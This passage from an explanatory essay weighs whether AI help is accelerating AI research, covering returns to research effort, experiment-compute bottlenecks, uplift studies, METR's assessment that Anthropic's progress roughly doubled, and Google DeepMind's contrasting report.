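Whitfill and Wu's conditions apply once AI can replace every human researcher. Tadepalli models the period before that, when people still do some of the work. He separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much work each chip does on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and its speed depends on the slower one.

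Suppose AI's efficiency improves quickly but its capability does not. An AI company would soon have millions of AI workers that finish their tasks almost at once and then wait for people to do the rest. The human tasks would come to determine the speed of the whole project, as in Amdahl's law.

Now suppose AI's capability improves quickly but its efficiency does not. The company employs 100 people, and its chips can do the work of another 900. AI learns to do one task after another, but the chips do no more work in total, so each new task takes computing power away from the others. Even if AI could do everything, the company would never have more than the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. Progress slows because improvements get harder to find while the workforce stays the same size.

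Tadepalli measures progress in efficiency and in capability by separate returns. The efficiency return is his r of 1.07. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Both returns must be above 1 for an explosion.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Together with the growth in research staff, these figures imply that each doubling of cumulative research divides the human share of the work by about 2.5. That raises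 the ceiling on research effort about 11-fold, or 3.45 doublings, so the capability return is 3.45.

The 95% range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. If extra work on one task could not make up for too little work on another, the capability return would be about 1.35. Tadepalli fits the spread of task lengths to only the 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would lower the return to about 1.4. Either change alone leaves the return above 1, but both together lower it to about 0.5.

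The time horizon may also be a poor guide to which research tasks AI can take over. Tadepalli assumes that a model able to do eight-hour tasks can do any shorter task, but deciding which experiment to run may take a researcher ten minutes and still be the hardest part of the project. METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and automatic scoring, which research often lacks. Both problems make 3.45 more likely to be too high than too low.

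Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, which produced an explosion. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but capability did not, and in the remaining 7% neither did.

He says the 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Different ranges would give a different share. The data are noisy and describe past AI development, in which people did most of the work. The model also leaves out things that could change the result in either direction. It doesn't include experiment compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop. It also leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any person, because in the model,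 being better at a task only means doing it more efficiently.

### Methods that need large training runs

Better software can let a company run more experiments on the same hardware. If it halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. Thinking and experiments can then grow together, and φ can be 1 even if research needs them in fixed proportions.

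Whitfill and Wu's frontier-size version rules out this possibility. They assume a company uses efficiency gains to train better models, so an experiment at the largest scale takes as many chips as before. The company could instead keep experimenting on less capable models, but only if the lessons carry over to its best ones.

Evidence from past methods suggests that small experiments often don't show how much a method will help in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with older and newer methods and estimated how the differences would grow with scale. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, about half the figure that Tadepalli took from their work. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance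 between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88% of the gain, and both help more in larger training runs.

The gain was much smaller for small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that in training runs of 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring over the same period.

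Researchers can easily overlook methods that help only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits were not obvious. It later became important in large models. A company that relied on small experiments would find methods like layer normalisation, which speeds up training and has helped models of all sizes, but might reject methods like multi-query attention.

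Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a simple formula:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is the model's capability and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because the training run is too small to benefit from the better algorithms. If all software progress worked like this and hardware stayed fixed, AI researchers would soon be unable to raise capability any further, no matter how many there were.

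The actual effect is probably weaker, since existing chips already allow very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also studied only pretraining, and their findings rest on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in their main experiments had only about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at larger scale, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

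Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew. In runs held at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled only about every 13 months, with almost all of that gain coming from the Transformer. If future methods depend on scale in the same way, a company whose hardware stops growing would make much slower software progress than the historical record suggests.

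Researchers have had little time to explore the new methods that may have become possible at today's largest scales, and an AI workforce might find many of them without any more chips. Finding them would still require large experiments, and a company can run only a limited number of these on fixed hardware.

### Getting more from each experiment

Better judgement could make up for some of the shortage. A smarter researcher can choose a more informative experiment, make it smaller, and learn more from the result. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this with a number for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test one thousandth the size of the largest training run is just as informative, the company can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu hold this number constant, which assumes AI would be no better at extrapolating than people.

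If AI's judgement kept improving, φ would not fall to zero, even in fixed proportions. If each doubling of the software level let researchers learn the same amount from experiments 20% smaller, the same chips could run 25% more experiments after each doubling, and φ would be 0.32. If each doubling halved the size of the experiments needed, φ would be 1. Judgement has to keep improving along with the software, because a single improvement raises research effort only once.

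A higher success rate can help only until nearly every experiment succeeds. Some methods also work differently at different scales, which limits how small experiments can be unless AI learns to predict from small runs which methods will work in large ones. Anthropic's test of next steps does not show how much more a better researcher would discover with the same chips.

How companies use their compute is a rough clue to whether more thinking helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that are running coding agents can't run experiments, so OpenAI evidently thought the extra thinking was worth losing some experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues think AI labour is still a small part of research spending. The shift is therefore weak evidence about the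 value of more thinking once thinking is abundant.

They suggest measuring σ directly by randomising research teams' labour as well as their compute budgets. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But a doubling is too small a change to distinguish between values of σ, because few managers could estimate their progress precisely enough. In the two-input example, twice the thinking raises research effort by 46% if σ is 2, by 41% if it is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5.

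Ten times the thinking would raise effort 4.3-fold, 3.2-fold or 1.8-fold, and these differences would be much easier to detect. Most companies couldn't give a team ten times as many human researchers, but they could give it ten times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in these experiments because it is cheaper than human labour.

Ten times as many agents would not necessarily have better ideas, so judgement needs a separate test. A company could give successive generations of its models the same research problem and compute for experiments, then use a full-size training run to check the improvements they found. If each generation found substantially more than the last, better judgement would be making up for the shortage of experiments. If the gains levelled off while larger compute budgets still helped, experiments would be the bottleneck.

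## How much AI help speeds AI research today

AI companies already use large amounts of AI labour in their research, so some effect of the feedback loop should be visible by now. Some studies measure uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI help than without it. Others measure acceleration, which is how many times faster AI improves than it used to. Uplift is normally larger than acceleration, because AI progress also depends on experiments and larger training runs.

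### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known test of how much AI speeds up developers. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

That result comes from tools that developers have since replaced. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

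Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, which was a problem for the study. Some would not take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers chose not to submit some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR measures a drop from 80 hours to 72, a saving of 10% instead of 26%.

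METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant the same task and access to AI. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

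This figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can time each version of the script.

Measuring the time needed to match a result can also make a small difference in quality look large. If people using Opus 4.6 made most of their gains in the first five hours, a slightly better result at 4.4 hours would count as saving 3.6 hours. The pilot is good evidence that newer models help more on this kind of work, but one task can't show how much faster a whole research project goes.

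### Eight times as much code

Companies can also measure how much their staff produce. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the figure implies for research, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. He presents the analysis as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

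If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the eightfold rise in code would be far more than researchers could use. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double the time they spent on other work, and would then need only twice as much code. So either they have found valuable uses for the extra code, or they are writing a lot of code they don't need.

Kwa first assumes that the extra code is as good as the old code and that researchers divide their time sensibly. If M is the increase in code and β the share of time that coding used to take (not the β of the idea-production equation), the simplest model gives:

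uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The answer hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other research work. In the table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two.

| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less of their time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they must then be coding extremely fast, which leaves a lot of time for everything else. If code substitutes easily for other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold rise, so the uplift is close to 2.8 either way.

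Kwa then considers that the real uplift could be lower because AI may write longer code to do the same job. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. But AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, so longer code probably explains little of the later rise to 8 times in mid-2026.

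A bigger worry is that much of the new code may hardly matter. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to write code they would not have written by hand, such as code to chart how a project's tasks depend on one another, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Some researchers may also write more code than they need because coding has become fun.

Allowing for all this, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. He converts uplift into research speed using Ryan Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour. An uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require an uplift of 3.5. This agrees with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its pace of progress.

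### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. People also tend to judge the speedup by how long their current tasks would take by hand, including tasks they would never have done without AI, such as building an elaborate dashboard. For such tasks, the gain in value is much smaller than the gain in speed.

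Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

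Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, and they may be unusually keen on AI. But the same people reported both speed and value, so the gap between the two is less likely to come from who replied. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated in the same proportion, their fourfold gain would be roughly a two- to threefold gain in value, close to Kwa's estimate.

Staff surveys can also make AI's contribution look too small. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic used an earlier survey as evidence that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

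In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts the fourfold figure. It suggests surveying a few employees who understand exactly what each definition of uplift means, rather than a representative sample of staff. Companies could then correct the answers for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

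METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which avoids guessing what a line of code or an hour of work is worth. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

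Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

Their main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

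| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR judges overall that the pace has about doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

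METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that their scores are a poor guide to how fast Anthropic is improving.

The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in pace before or after, could explain the scores of the released models. A jump alone no longer explains the scores when the unreleased models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

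The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate matched the data well. A jump raises capabilities only once, so if part of the rise was a jump, a forecast that assumes continued growth at 1.9 times the old rate would be too high.

The index also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for AI to learn. METR (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged a substantial step up on tasks whose results a computer can check, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. An early version of that model was one of the unreleased models in the assessment.

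Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the AI Futures Project used in its forecast.

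Outsiders can't check that guess. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that Anthropic had removed. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

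Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, though its public wording made it sound lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

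The factor of 2 matters because it is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but says Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold by then.

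The acceleration was larger than several forecasters expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is evidence against the models behind those forecasts, though the cause remains uncertain.

### A new training method instead of AI help

The acceleration could have come from a better way of training models. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this.

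The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that this earlier acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar in 2024. Their progress sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, and they then overtook OpenAI's. If AI help had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace has roughly doubled once. Nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

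This explanation fits the timing and size of the change without a feedback loop. METR also thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but it thinks AI help has since become the main reason progress has stayed fast. Its reasons are in the redacted evidence. The index alone can't distinguish the two explanations while the new pace stays steady.

A steady pace is not evidence against AI help either. The easy gains from a new training method should run out, and the pace should then fall back unless something else replaces them. More AI help could be replacing those gains, which would keep the pace steady.

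### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that speedup at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and the efficiency of algorithms. Researchers' work improves the algorithms, while training compute grows as before. If algorithms used to supply 60 of every 100 units of growth in effective compute and larger training runs supplied the other 40, algorithms would have to supply 160 units to double the total, or 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra puts this figure at about 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

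She then assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, and that σ between them is 1. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

This step depends heavily on σ. The next table shows the uplift needed to make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast with the same supply of experiments, calculated with the two-input formula from the previous section.

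| σ between thinking and experiments | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | impossible, because the ceiling is 2 |

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. She thinks the uplift may need to reach about 10 after several months. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models.

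Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers get ten days of work done in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

The last step depends heavily on when AI became the main cause. Suppose research effort used to double every year, algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, and AI supplies all the extra effort. If σ is 1, the uplift must start at 6.3 and reach about 10 after three months, in line with Cotra's estimate. It would have to reach 50 after a full year. Since nobody reports an average uplift of 50, AI probably did not cause the whole acceleration from October 2025 onwards, unless another assumption is wrong.

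A tenfold uplift would also mean a fourfold increase since the spring, when Kwa's estimate was 2.5. In METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. Two improvements of that size would multiply the uplift by 3.2, to about 8, but only if the newer models helped as much with the rest of research as with speeding up a script. The staff's figure of 12 is weak evidence for a tenfold uplift, because self-reports have been too high before.

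Cotra expects the uplift to keep growing as models improve. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even if today's uplift is large, the extrapolation holds only if each further improvement in AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

### Early automation without an explosion

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is already better at it, and improving faster, than he had thought. He considers them only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware.

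He examines each link in the loop, starting with the one from AI capabilities to research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index came with a large rise in the amount of work AI could do.

The next link is from labour to total research effort. Progress roughly doubled in pace even though compute did not start growing faster. Davidson therefore rejects the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra experiments. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow progress later. The doubling also doesn't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing, since some new methods may work only at larger scale. METR publicly concluded that it saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, which counts against both worries, but Anthropic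 redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

How firmly METR's result rules out a strong bottleneck depends on which figure in its range is right, and the low end is consistent with one. If total progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI caused 80% of the gain, and algorithms used to supply 60% of progress, then algorithms are improving 1.4 times as fast. Even with σ at 0.5, an uplift of 2.3 would be enough to produce that speedup.

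The last link runs from research effort back to capabilities, and Davidson thinks it is slightly stronger than he had believed. Some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making gains easier to find, rather than from more effort. He argues that the less we credit AI labour for the recent speed-up, the more we should credit this link, because something must have caused it. Nostalgebraist's explanation would therefore imply a higher r, at least for a while, even though it removes the evidence for a higher φ.

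The capabilities index can be used to check roughly whether the whole loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, with r near 1, this requires each point on the Epoch index to raise research effort by about 15%. According to dprkay, the recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year. Suppose the uplift to labour rose from nothing to tenfold during that year, which overstates the increase because AI was already helping at the start. Labour would then rise by about 8% per point. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, research effort would rise by only about 4% per point, well below the required 15%.

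On these figures, F would be about 0.5 if labour were the only input and about 0.3 with experiments included, so the loop would still be damped. The calculation assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is equivalent to about one point on Epoch AI's, and it averages over a year. The current F would be higher if most of the rise in uplift came in the last few months, or if r were well above 1. But even if Cotra is right about a tenfold uplift, that alone does not show that the loop has passed the threshold.

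Davidson remains less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is. He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he doubts that society could cope with that pace.

### Why Google DeepMind reports no speed-up

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that, as of October 2026, Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

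A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior executives, gave a view closer to Anthropic's. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

His remark and the October report could both be true. Suppose a company's research effort has to double every year to keep progress steady. If slower growth in staff and chips supplies only a 1.5-fold increase, AI help that raises effort by another third makes up the difference. AI then accounts for about two fifths of the growth in effort, and progress would slow without it, but the company's index shows no acceleration. AI help may also have grown in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking less precisely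 than the report.

The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic may be real. By Anthropic's count, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level supervision. At Google DeepMind, about 12% of code changes needed no human contribution. The two figures measure different things, but they are consistent with Google DeepMind having delegated less of its work to AI. Anthropic's researchers may also have had models that were better at research, or found better ways to use them.

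The difference between the companies could also come from the timing of new training methods. If nostalgebraist is right, a company's progress speeds up when it gets large-scale reinforcement learning to work, and companies did this at different times. Google DeepMind's index could then be steady because its speedup came before the period examined, or because its earlier methods had already produced much of the gain. In that case, the difference would be weak evidence about the effect of AI help.

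Measurement could also explain some of the gap. Each company used its own index, and METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With that much uncertainty, a company could easily mistake a real speedup of 1.2 or 1.3 times for a steady trend, especially over less than a year.

The companies also choose how to describe their results. In August, Anthropic publicly stressed that it had not reached a factor of 2, while its private estimate was just below 2 and might have been above it. Google DeepMind's "no significant speed-up" could also describe a modest acceleration. METR could compare Anthropic's public wording with internal data, but the October account of Google DeepMind's progress comes from the company itself.
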